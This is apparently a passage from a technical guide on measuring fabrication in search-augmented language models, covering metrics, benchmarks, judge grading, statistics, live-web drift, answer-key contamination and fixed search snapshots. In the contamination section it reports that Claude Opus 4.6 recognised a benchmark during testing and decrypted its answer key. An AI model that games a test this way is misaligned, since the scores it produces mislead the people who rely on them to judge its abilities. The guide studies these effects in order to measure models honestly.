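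Unanswerable questions mostly avoid this problem. If none of them can be answered correctly, C is zero in every arm, so W/N and W/(W+A) are equal and both include every question. W/(C+W) is then useless, since it equals 100% whenever the model answers any question.

High values of W/(W+A) are also easy to misread. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies only to the 61% of questions GPT-5 didn't get right, so the model gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions.

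The harmonic mean in the last row of the table is 2 × accuracy × precision / (accuracy + precision). Wei and colleagues call it the F-score, and Zhang and colleagues call it RA-F1. It is low if either accuracy or precision is low, which makes it a convenient single number, but it rewards guessing. Written in terms of counts, it is

F = 2C / (N + C + W)

Replacing an abstention with a guess that has probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F whenever p is greater than F/2. In the closed-book arm above, any guess with a better than 23.5% chance of being right would improve the score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers as an alternative.

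The F-score can hide differences in how often models give wrong answers. In the SimpleQA paper's results, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have similar F-scores, 38.4 and 35.0. But GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrong and almost never abstained, while Claude answered 36.1% wrong and abstained on 35.0%.

### Ready-made questions

SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. Two people had to give the same answer to each question independently. A third person then answered a sample of 1,000, and Wei and colleagues used the results to estimate that about 3% of the questions were faulty. SimpleQA also made it standard to label answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which correspond to C, W and A.

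In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report further problems with SimpleQA, including incorrect reference answers and many near-duplicates, such as 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed duplicates, rebalanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and kept 1,000 questions.

SimpleQA Verified is the better test of a model's memory but, on its own, a poor test of whether search reduces fabrication. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score almost perfectly on it. If the search arm failed on only 20 questions, W/(W+A) would be calculated from those 20 alone. Results on this set show that search can retrieve well-documented facts, but they provide little evidence of what a model does when a search fails.

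The choice of questions also favours search. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got wrong. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all missed. Both sets therefore have a larger share of questions that models can't reliably answer from memory than everyday use does, so the benefit of search will probably look larger on them.

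In a comparison that uses a snapshot, the snapshot has to contain the answers. This is easier with FACTS Parametric, a closed-book set described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), because Wikipedia supports every answer. AA-Omniscience would need a much more varied snapshot because its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An experimenter would still have to add unanswerable questions to either set. If the search arm uses the live web, it may find the benchmark's published answers.

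### Grading the answers

String matching takes fewer resources than any other way of grading answers. In the strict version, the response must match the reference answer except for differences such as capitalization and punctuation. Chandradevan and colleagues use a looser version, in which the response only has to contain the reference answer, and they identify abstentions with a fixed list of phrases such as "I don't know". String matching gives the same result every time, but it doesn't take the meaning of the response into account.

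The usual alternative is a judging model, a language model that labels each response, given the question and the reference. It can recognise a correct answer in different words, but it needs rules for hedged answers, and different rules give different counts. The responses below are adapted from examples in SimpleQA Verified's grading prompt. The question is about the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reference is "Malia and Sasha".

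| Response | Looser string matching | SimpleQA Verified's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sasha and Malia Obama | Wrong, because the order differs | Correct |
| Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct, or abstained if "not sure" is on the list | Correct |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie | Correct | Not attempted |
| Possibly James, but please check | Wrong, or abstained if the list includes such hedges | Incorrect |

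Strict matching would mark all four as wrong.

A judging model doesn't always apply its rules consistently. Haas and colleagues ran the original SimpleQA grader ten times on each response, with a high randomness setting, and read the responses on which its labels varied most. The grader had trouble with hedges, approximate numbers, correct answers with added remarks, and claims that the information didn't exist or was hard to find. One such response said the model couldn't find a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán in the major databases, and suggested his name might be slightly different.

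The revised grader counts a hedged answer only if it commits to one candidate. Many numerical reference answers also have an accepted range, except those that need an exact match. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the revised grader accepts 8,333, which the original grader marked as incorrect.

Other studies classify responses differently. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* counts a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or essential caveats. A response such as "possibly James, but please check" could therefore count as an abstention in one study and a wrong answer in another.

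Grading errors matter most when they affect one arm more than another. A search arm is likely to produce many responses like "I couldn't find it", which the original SimpleQA grader labelled inconsistently, while a closed-book arm may say "I don't know". Suppose the model abstains on 200 of 300 unanswerable questions in each arm. If a grader mistakes 10% of the search arm's abstentions for wrong answers, but none of the closed-book arm's, search will appear to raise the fabrication rate by 6.7 percentage points.

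To audit a judge, the experimenter draws a random sample of responses for each label in each arm. At least two people then label the sample without seeing the judge's label or, as far as possible, which arm a response came from. The results should show which labels the judge confuses, since an overall percentage can hide a weakness on abstentions. Wei and colleagues informally checked 300 responses, 100 per label, and disagreed with their judge on only two.

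Agreement between several judging models can't replace checking against human labels, because the judges can make the same mistake. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, three judges agreed on 89.4% of decisions about answers and 92.3% of decisions about abstentions, but the judge matched human annotators only 84% of the time.

People disagree too, especially about partial credit. Thakur and colleagues measured agreement on accuracy scores with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between the judges and people, but only 0.42 between one person and another. The three judges also differed in strictness by up to 12.1 points on average, so the researchers averaged their scores. Comparing arms graded by different judges would therefore be a serious mistake.

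### How many questions are enough

A rate measured on a few hundred questions is only an estimate of the rate on all similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard 95% interval for a rate p measured on n questions:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

With 300 questions and a rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.7 percentage points either way, and halving its width takes four times as many questions. Thakur and colleagues found that one large Qwen3 model correctly abstained on 51.7% of their 300 unanswerable questions, with an interval from 46.0% to 57.3% by a slightly different formula.

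The n in a rate's margin of error is the rate's own denominator. In the worked example, the search arm's 60% is a share of 200 failures, so its margin of error is 6.8 points, even though the experiment had 1,000 questions.

Comparing two arms adds the uncertainty of both, unless the analysis pairs their answers by question. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard in every arm. Suppose the model is wrong on 160 of 300 questions closed-book and on 140 with search, a difference of 6.7 points. Treating the arms as separate samples gives a margin of error of 8.0 points, too wide to rule out chance.

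Now suppose that 120 questions were wrong in both arms, 40 only closed-book and 20 only with search. McNemar's test uses only the 60 questions that one arm got wrong and the other didn't. If search made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be wrong in either arm, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur a little over 1% of the time. The paired margin is 5.0 points, so the estimated reduction is between about 1.7 and 11.7 points.

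The share of questions that change, d, also determines how large an experiment needs to be. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% level requires roughly d × (2.8/Δ)² questions. If 20% of questions change and the true difference is five points, the experiment needs about 630 questions.

McNemar's test works for W/N but not directly for the other two rates, whose denominators differ between arms. For those, the experimenter can use a paired bootstrap, repeatedly resampling questions with replacement, keeping each question's results from both arms together, and recalculating the difference between arms each time. The spread of these differences gives the confidence interval.

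A confidence interval can be too narrow if it treats related questions as independent. Models tend to answer questions from the same page right or wrong together, and Miller found that allowing for such groups can make the standard error three times larger. Thakur and colleagues therefore took at most ten questions from any page. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, so that several paraphrases of one question don't count as independent evidence.

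A model's answers also vary from run to run. The software library paper *evalci* (2026) reports that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Repeating the whole loop several times and averaging the results for each question reduces this noise. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting for this purpose, because that changes the behaviour under study.

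Testing many models also creates false positives. With 40 comparisons at the 5% level, about two will look significant by chance even if search has no effect, so Thakur's and Chandradevan's teams both corrected for the number of tests.

### Checking someone else's claim

The worked example would support both the headline "search cuts hallucinations by 60%", because 12% is 60% lower than 30%, and the headline "search raises the hallucination rate to 60%". A reader faced with either one can check the following:

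- **Counts.** Look for the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained responses in each arm, and calculate all three rates. Accuracy and any one of the rates are usually enough to recover the counts.
- **Baseline.** Make sure the closed-book arm used the same version of the same model. Many product announcements compare a new model with search to an old one without it.
- **Prompts.** Read them side by side. If only the search arm had permission to abstain, the comparison can't separate the effect of search from the effect of the prompt.
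- **Question selection.** Find out whether the authors kept questions because models had failed on them from memory.
- **Unanswerable questions.** If there are none, the result doesn't show what happens when the answer isn't there to be found. If there are some, check how the authors ruled out the model's memory as well as the documents.
- **Labels.** See how the grader treated hedges, premise denials and runs that ended without a final response, and whether people checked its labels in every arm.
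- **Uncertainty.** Look for an interval on the difference between arms, calculated from paired questions. Separate intervals for each arm don't provide this.
- **Documents.** Check whether the search arm used a stored collection that someone else could search again.

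## Why results on the live web cannot be repeated

When the search arm uses the live web, nobody can search the same documents again. A second team with the same questions, prompts and model may get different numbers and cannot easily tell whether the first result was wrong or the web has changed.

### What changes between two runs

In the illustrated run about Shirley Temple, the second search returned her page, which listed her government posts. On the live web, that step could fail a month later. An editor may shorten the page and remove the posts. The search engine may drop the page from first to sixth without notice, so a loop that reads only five results would miss it. A redesign may also move the text to a place the page-reading tool doesn't check.

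Some sites block automated visitors. Liu, Li and Tan (2026) ran 16 models on 100 web-search tasks in *LongSearchEval*, then had a judging model open the pages each answer cited. When none of those pages would load, for example because of a timeout or a block on bots, they labelled the answer unverifiable instead of wrong. Unverifiable answers ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5.4 to 11.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini scored 38.5 out of 100, and would have scored 50.2 if every unverifiable answer had been right. The score therefore depends quite a lot on which sites happen to respond.

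The provider can also change the model, since a model name in a program may be an alias that the provider later points to a newer version. Built-in search tools are even harder to keep constant, because a provider can replace the search engine behind them without changing the model. Kale's accuracy figures for four models with built-in search describe those tools as they were when Kale ran them.

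The model's own randomness is a separate source of variation. Averaging repeated runs reduces it but doesn't correct for drift, because ten runs in one afternoon all search the web as it was that afternoon. A narrow confidence interval from those runs may hold only for that day.

To separate random variation between runs from changes over time, an experimenter can run each question twice within an hour and again a month later. Suppose 10% of the labels (correct, wrong or abstained) change between the runs an hour apart, and 18% between the runs a month apart. Roughly eight points then come from changes to the web, the search engine or the provider's model. Repeating the month-apart comparison on a snapshot, where the pages and search engine stay fixed, would show how much of that comes from the model.

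### How much drift researchers have measured

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the scores of finished answers change over time. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and a judging model checks an agent's claims against the current version of the pages the agent cited. They judged one unchanged set of runs on all 77 tasks three times. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days.

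The judge's randomness is unlikely to explain a fall of 7.6 points, because judging another fixed set of runs five times gave scores between 85.5% and 86.3%. The cited pages had changed, and some may have stopped loading. The agents hadn't become worse. When Huang and colleagues ran three agents afresh 30 days apart and judged each run promptly, the scores showed no systematic decline and the agents kept the same overall ranking, though about 13% of the orderings between agents on individual tasks changed.

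The fall therefore shows how quickly answers go out of date, and late judging can make an outdated answer look fabricated. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that CVPR 2027 would be in Nashville, but the page it cited gave Seattle. Huang and colleagues think the model wrote down the city of an earlier meeting without checking. But if the organisers had moved the conference between the run and the judging, a correct answer would have left the same record. Many of the tasks also involve prices and availability, which change faster than the facts in a set like SimpleQA. The score also combines accuracy with how complete and usable the work is.

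*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested repeatability without a model. It resent the requests from 246 recorded runs in which an agent had used online services, such as law databases and weather data. Of the 938 requests that completed, 67% returned a different result. Only 0.4% failed because the service's interface had changed or its data had disappeared, but this figure excludes another 320 requests that failed for unknown reasons. If all of those failures were permanent, the failure rate would be 26%. Most of the changes therefore produced no error message to warn the experimenter.

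Drift depended heavily on the subject. Services for software developers returned identical results 90% of the time, reference works 27%, and science and health sources 19%. Law and compliance services made up 46% of the requests, and without them the overall share of identical results would rise to about 38%. A live rerun would change the results for some topics much more than for others, which is why Kamiński and colleagues regard live scoring as biased as well as noisy.

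Their figure doesn't measure a change in fabrication either, because no model was answering questions and the count doesn't separate trivial changes from ones that would alter an answer. Drift could also push fabrication in either direction. If a page disappears, the loop may guess at a question that it used to answer and should now decline. A new page can also answer a question that the experimenter chose as unanswerable, as happens with the Sulfur Cube question once a search can reach a page about the creature. Neither study measured the change in fabrication directly, which would require repeated live runs of one model version, with counts of correct, wrong and abstained responses each time.

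### When the search finds the test itself

Researchers publish their question sets so that others can use them. A search agent that looks for an unusual phrase from a question may therefore find a file containing both the question and its answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, calls this search-time contamination. For about 3% of the questions in three benchmarks, including SimpleQA, the study's agents found the dataset with its correct answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

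When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the exposed questions fell by about 15%. Those were only 3% of the questions, so the drop changes an overall score by less than half a point. A later version of the paper reports a difference of up to 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Further experiments led Han and colleagues to conclude that Hugging Face may not be the only source of leaks, so blocking it isn't enough to rule out leaks in a live test.

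Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks across the wider web. They distinguish three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage.** The search results include an address that points to a benchmark or to a site likely to host one. The agent may never open the page.
- **Question-context leakage.** A page that the agent retrieves contains the wording of the question, or the passage that its author worked from, but not the answer.
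- **Explicit answer leakage.** The page contains both the question and its correct answer.

They detect metadata leakage with a list of address patterns, including Hugging Face, flashcard sites and the names of benchmarks. For question context, they find the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divide its length by the length of the question. For explicit answers, a judging model reads the page and counts a leak only if it finds long verbatim passages of the question with the correct answer attached. A similar exam question about a patient of a different age doesn't count. On 160 questions that people had also labelled, this check caught 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

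Metadata leakage is weak evidence of a problem. The patterns used to detect it include common words such as "test" and "question", so the address of a page about a blood test could match. Question-context leakage isn't always a problem, because a search loop is supposed to find the passage behind a factual question. Explicit answer leakage clearly is a problem, since the agent can copy the answer without finding any evidence for it.

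Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight search agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The table shows its accuracy. The last column, calculated from the published counts, excludes only the questions with an explicit answer leak.

| Question set | Questions with an explicit leak | Search off | Search on, all questions | Search on, no metadata leak | Search on, no explicit leak |
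|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 84.9% |
| MMLU, medical part | 42 of 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 28.4% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| HLE-149 | 3 of 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 74.4% | 75.8% |

The paper's main claim is that contamination inflates performance by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without metadata leakage. Copied answers can't explain the whole gap, because the agent found only three, which could raise its score on the 149 questions by at most two points. The comparison also assumes that questions with and without leakage are equally hard, and the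 sample is too small to rule out chance. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on questions without leakage than it did overall.

Excluding only the explicit leaks also assumes equal difficulty but gives a more plausible estimate. The estimated inflation is 0.2 to 0.4 points on four of the sets, 1.5 on HLE-149 and 2.4 on MedMCQA. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites have copied its questions widely.

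An explicit leak had a large effect on the run in which it occurred. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 8% of the time before such a leak and 90% of the time on the next step. The 8% figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted a missing provisional answer as wrong. On four of the sets, a page with only the question's wording made an explicit leak more likely later in the run.

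A leak doesn't always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could raise its score only slightly. Restricting search to certain sources doesn't prevent leaks if the benchmark was drawn from those sources. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources, had no leaks on MedQA. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the medical database PubMed, its leakage rate was 78% according to the paper's main text and 65% according to an appendix.

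A capable agent may also look for a benchmark's answers. While being tested on BrowseComp, the live-web forerunner of BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answer key, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). After finding three more unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It also removed the leaks and reran 11 flagged questions from a multi-agent test, and the model still got eight right. In the same kind of check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got five of 11 right. Counting every leaked question as a false success would therefore overstate how much the leaks inflated the scores.

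### Why contamination favours the search arm

Score inflation of one or two points may not matter much on a leaderboard where every system can search. It matters more in a comparison with closed-book answering, because a model without tools can't look up the answer key.

Suppose the answers to 30 of 1,000 test questions have leaked onto the web. Without the leaks, the model with search would have answered 12 of the 30 correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstained on six. If it copies all 30 leaked answers, its wrong answers fall by 12, or 1.2 percentage points, while the closed-book count stays the same. A true three-point reduction in wrong answers from search would then look like 4.2 points.

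The loop also makes more searches than single-shot retrieval, so it has more chances to find the published answers, and contamination will tend to favor it in that comparison too. Contamination can also affect unanswerable questions. If the published file gives "unanswerable" as the reference, an agent that finds the file can abstain without judging the evidence.

Training text can also contain benchmark answers. This mostly helps the closed-book arm, which has no other source, and so makes search look less useful. The two kinds of contamination bias the comparison in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

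### What live tests are good for

Some questions still require tests on the live web, such as how often a commercial assistant fabricates answers. People who use the assistant get its current search engine and whatever pages load that day. Outsiders usually can't connect its built-in search to their own collection of documents, so they have to test the product as it is.

Live tests can also include questions about last week's events, while a snapshot contains nothing after its date. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the problem that search agents may only be verifying what they already know. Questions about recent events help with this because the model can't have memorised the answers in training. Newly written questions also have no published answer key, though they lose this advantage once someone posts them.

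Another argument Huang and colleagues make for judging answers against the live web is that an answer based on an old price is less useful to the person who acts on it. They therefore want the score to fall when the price changes. That makes sense for shopping advice, but a study of fabrication should judge an answer by the evidence the model had when it answered, so the judge should read copies of the pages saved during the run.

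Ishmam and Marino (2026) describe a similar trade-off in *TIMEWARP* for agents that operate websites. Simulated sites behave consistently, but they don't capture how the web changes, and results on them often generalise poorly. The live web changes too unpredictably for a controlled study. They compromised by building three sites, each in six designs from different eras of the web, and keeping each site's content and tasks the same across designs, so that any change in performance between versions comes from the design.

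Experimenters comparing the three arms on the live web can run every arm on a question within minutes, so that both search arms have access to nearly the same web. They can save everything the tools return, check it for leaked answers and publish the dates of the runs. They can then repeat the comparison a month later. The reduction in wrong answers may differ, because changes to the web affect only the arms with search. If the reduction is similar on both dates and also appears on a snapshot, it is unlikely to be due to what was on the web in one particular month.

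## Making a fixed snapshot to search in

When a system searches a fixed snapshot, changes in its results can't come from changes in the web. The system in *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (2026) scored differently on a second run when every prompt included a live Wikipedia page. Two runs agreed on all 153 questions with the fetch switched off.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, wanted a snapshot that contained all the evidence each question needs, had enough misleading text to make that evidence hard to find, and was small enough for a research group to handle. To study fabrication, the experimenter also has to know which questions can't be answered from the snapshot.

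### The main kinds of snapshot

The most widely used snapshot is a copy of English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, which *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin and colleagues, 2020) split into 21 million passages of 100 words. BrowseComp-Plus uses a much smaller set of web pages, collected around its own questions. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a search service over two large web crawls, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a web search that returns only text stored up to a chosen date. Researchers can also save the responses from a live search engine and replay them.

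| Snapshot | Size | Date of the text | Answers it is likely to hold | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 21 million passages | December 2018 | Encyclopedia facts known by then | Free text; over two days to index with a large embedding model |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 web pages | 2025 | Those to its own 830 questions | Free; needs little computing |
| ClueWeb22-B, English part | About 87 million web pages | 2022 | Facts on much-visited sites | Free search service after signing a licence |
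| FineWeb, one crawl | Over 180 million web pages | December 2024 | A wider but noisier range of facts | Free search service |
| Response log | As many searches as earlier runs made | The days of those runs | Whatever those searches returned | Almost nothing to replay, but new queries need a live search |
| Web search with a cutoff date | All pages that the provider has stored | Any chosen date | Most facts on the open web by then | Depends on the provider keeping the service running |

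A large collection may still lack the answer to a particular question. ClueWeb22-B contains pages sampled by a commercial search engine's estimate of their importance, so a fact that appears only on a local history site may well be missing. Wikipedia is a better choice for the Shirley Temple question and other facts about well-known people. For a specialised subject, experimenters will usually have to collect their own pages, as Thakur and colleagues did for *Minecraft*.

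The big crawls also need a different kind of index. Ning and colleagues turned each page into a vector of 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, 87 million pages take up about 360 GB, and comparing a query with every vector would be slow. Their index instead links each vector to its near neighbours, and a search follows those links towards the query. It found 90% to 95% of the ten pages that an exact search would have returned, depending on how many candidates it examined. The rankings stay stable from run to run.

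The search service from Ning and colleagues responds in under half a second. It can also return the stored text of a page, given its address, so a judge can read a cited page as it was when the crawler saved it. Users of the free service depend on its operators not to change the index, so a local copy is safer for a published comparison. Ning and colleagues provide the code for one.

A response log is the simplest option. The program stores each search response under a key and returns the stored copy if the same request comes again. The key is usually a hash, a short string computed from the request that changes completely if one character of the request changes. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and makes a live call only when the log has no matching key. Its log is for the program that scores answers to hazardous science questions and looks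 up the claims in them. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a live commercial search service. It recommends running all systems within a short period and releasing the raw search responses.

Logs suit a scoring program that makes the same requests every time, but they work poorly for a search loop, which writes new queries on each run. If the logged run searched for "Shirley Temple government position" and a new run searches for "Shirley Temple government post", the keys differ and the log has nothing to return. Running a live search instead would bring back the drift that the log was meant to prevent. Returning an empty result would put the new model at a disadvantage against the one whose queries filled the log. A log is good for re-examining a finished run, but testing a new model requires a collection that it can search freely.

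### Searching the web as it was on a date

A search service with a cutoff date comes closest to the real web. The search tools in OWE-Bench could work just as well for a factual test, although the benchmark's scores don't apply to factual questions because its 26 tasks are all in engineering. Every request includes a cutoff of 1 October 2026, which the agent never sees. One tool returns up to ten results with short extracts. The other returns a page's text as stored on or before the cutoff, never the live page.

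Cole and colleagues tested the service for leaks in several ways. It returned none of 1,100 items created after the cutoff dates they set. When they read whole search sessions, they found material that was too new or impossible to date in 3 of 300 sessions about research papers and 1 of 300 about software libraries.

They also used forecasting to test whether later facts leaked into the snapshot. A model used the service to predict the outcomes of 150 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, with a cutoff before each outcome was known. Its predictions were about as good as the market's prices on the cutoff dates. When they replaced the stored pages with pages filtered only by publication date, the model beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). That is a large gain, since always forecasting 50% scores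 0.25. It probably happened because a page published in March and updated in June keeps its March date, and the update reveals the outcome. Filtering by publication date is therefore not enough to keep later facts out of a snapshot.

The cutoff also did not recreate the search engine's old rankings. In matched pairs of papers and software packages, the service slightly favoured those that became prominent after the cutoff, by about as much as live search does. An agent may therefore find an important page more easily than a person could have on that date.

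*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) combines an archive with the live web. For a request of ten results, five come from pages captured before the cutoff and up to five come from live search. A screening step withholds any live page that contains later information, and the system doesn't replace it. This gives wider coverage than the archive alone, but the live results can change between runs, so only the archive half is strictly a snapshot.

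### How Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus

The original BrowseComp has 1,266 hard questions with short answers, but no record of the pages that support those answers. Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model with web search. They asked it to split the question into clues and list a page and a piece of evidence for each clue. It failed for 124 questions. Chen and colleagues then fetched the listed pages and dropped another 137 questions because at least one page wouldn't load or didn't exist.

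Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They had to mark the exact words that supported each clue and decide whether the clues together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for more pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. When they checked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average. In the end, 830 questions passed.

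The students also labelled "gold documents", Chen and colleagues' term for pages that contain the final answer. The answer doesn't have to appear there word for word. If the question asks how many papers someone has published and the answer is seven, a page that lists the seven papers without stating the number is a gold document, although a string search for the answer would miss it.

To find misleading pages, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler queries. They sent these to Google through a paid service and collected up to 100 results for each. Pages in the finished collection average about 5,200 words. Each question has an average of 6.1 pages of evidence, 2.9 gold documents and 76 misleading pages.

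A test of whether the labelled evidence contained the answers gave GPT-4.1 all of that evidence for each question, with no searching. It got 93.5% right, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. People then reviewed the other 6.5% and confirmed that the evidence did answer those questions. This strongly supports calling all 830 questions answerable from the full pages.

In the main experiments, however, the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each page. For 13.5% of the questions, or about 112, no gold document had the answer in those tokens. An agent that couldn't open the whole page might be right to abstain on these questions, although the experimenter's labels would count them as answerable. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for opening pages raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

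The selection also makes the benchmark easier than the original. A question stayed in the benchmark only if o3 or a student could find evidence for every clue on pages that software could load. The 436 excluded questions probably include many of the hardest.

### The same agent with a different retriever

Because the pages are fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search method and keep everything else the same. They ran each agent once with BM25 and once with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large embedding model.

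| Agent | Correct, BM25 | Correct, embedding | Evidence found, BM25 | Evidence found, embedding | Searches per question, BM25 / embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 21.3% | 47.3% | 10.0 / 9.0 |

The choice of retriever could change which model scored higher. GPT-5 beat o3 when both used the same retriever, but o3 with the embedding model beat GPT-5 with BM25. Someone who compared two commercial assistants, each with its own search engine, could easily credit a model with an advantage that came from its search engine.

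These results show that a comparison between closed-book answering and search applies only to the retriever used. They don't prove that embedding search is better in general, since BM25 did much better on the same pages in the later Pi-Serini experiments. If an experimenter can add only one condition, a second retriever is a good choice.

Chen and colleagues counted answers only as right or not right, so the table can't show whether a better retriever reduced wrong answers or abstentions. Their pages and labels would let researchers measure this if the prompt permitted abstention.

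### From questions to a published snapshot

An experimenter who builds a new snapshot can work in this order:

1. Fix the questions. Write down the reference answers, the accepted variants and which questions are meant to be unanswerable. Anyone who chooses questions after seeing the collected pages will be tempted to keep those that work well. If some have to go later, report how many and why, as Chen and colleagues did.
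2. Collect the documents. Save each page's original file, its extracted text, its address and the time of capture, because the extraction software may lose a table that holds the answer. Gather misleading pages for the unanswerable questions too. Otherwise, a model could notice that only answerable questions bring up pages close to the topic.
3. Verify that the answers are present. Give a strong model the supporting documents directly, and have people read the cases it gets wrong. Then repeat the check on the text that the search tool will actually show.
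4. Build the index and give it a version number. Record how the software splits pages, the exact retriever and its settings, and the number of results per search. After any change, issue a new version and keep the old one.
5. Publish checksums. A checksum is a hash of a whole file, and if two teams' checksums match, they have the same file. It can't tell them whether the contents are correct. If copyright prevents the release of the text, a research licence like the one for ClueWeb22 may be an alternative.
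6. Log every call. Store each query, the results in order, the text that the model saw, any errors and the reason why the run ended.
7. Pin the versions of the model and the prompts. Record the precise model name, its randomness settings, the program's version and the full wording of the prompts and tool descriptions.

The tools matter as much as the pages. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes an offline search engine with functions to search the collection, open a full page, and find a phrase within that page. These functions are enough to prevent the problem with 512-token openings.

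The search tool must also have no access to the reference answers. In *Semantic Compression Trees* (2026), the retrieval code receives only the query and, in one set-up, the name of the document to search. The researchers also wrote a retriever that chooses passages using the reference answer, to confirm that their tests would reject it.

*Inspire* (2026), a benchmark for finding scientific papers, shows what a good record contains. Its run file has hashes of the prompts, tool description and scoring program, along with the model versions and search budget. For each question, it stores the queries and search results in order, and when each search result first appeared. Before a benchmark result enters the main table, a trial replay checks details such as date filtering and the scoring of failed runs. With records like these, a researcher can find out whether the model copied a wrong answer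 from a bad page, misread a good one or made the answer up.

Step 7 can't guarantee the same output twice for a model that runs on a company's servers. *Semantic Compression Trees* deals with this by storing every model response. In a second pass, the program had to request only 58 of about 14,900 responses again, and it reproduced every reported figure. This confirms the calculations but doesn't test whether the model would give the same answers today.

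### Deleting the evidence

Experimenters control the snapshot, so they can run tests that the live web doesn't allow. One is the removed-evidence test, in which they delete the documents that support an answer. A model that answers from evidence should then abstain more often.

The labels in BrowseComp-Plus allow two versions of this test. One deletes only the gold documents, so the agent can still use the earlier clues to identify the right person but can't find the requested fact. The other deletes all the evidence, including those clues. The first is probably the harder test of abstention, since the agent has made progress and has plenty of text about the right subject.

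Deletion can miss a passage that contains the answer. In the Shirley Temple example, deleting her page isn't enough if a list of former Chiefs of Protocol remains in the snapshot. She used her married name in public life, so a search for "Shirley Temple" would catch "Shirley Temple Black" but miss a passage about "Ambassador Black". If the model finds that passage and answers correctly, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it should have abstained.

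Searching for survivors with the question alone isn't reliable. When Chen and colleagues used the full BrowseComp questions as queries, BM25 found 4.7% of the evidence documents in its top 100 results, and the large embedding model found 47.7%. At that rate, even the embedding model would miss more than half of the survivors. A better check searches for the answer together with each name in the question, uses every retriever in the experiment, and has a judging model read the results. The experimenter repeats the check after each round of deletions until it finds no more survivors.

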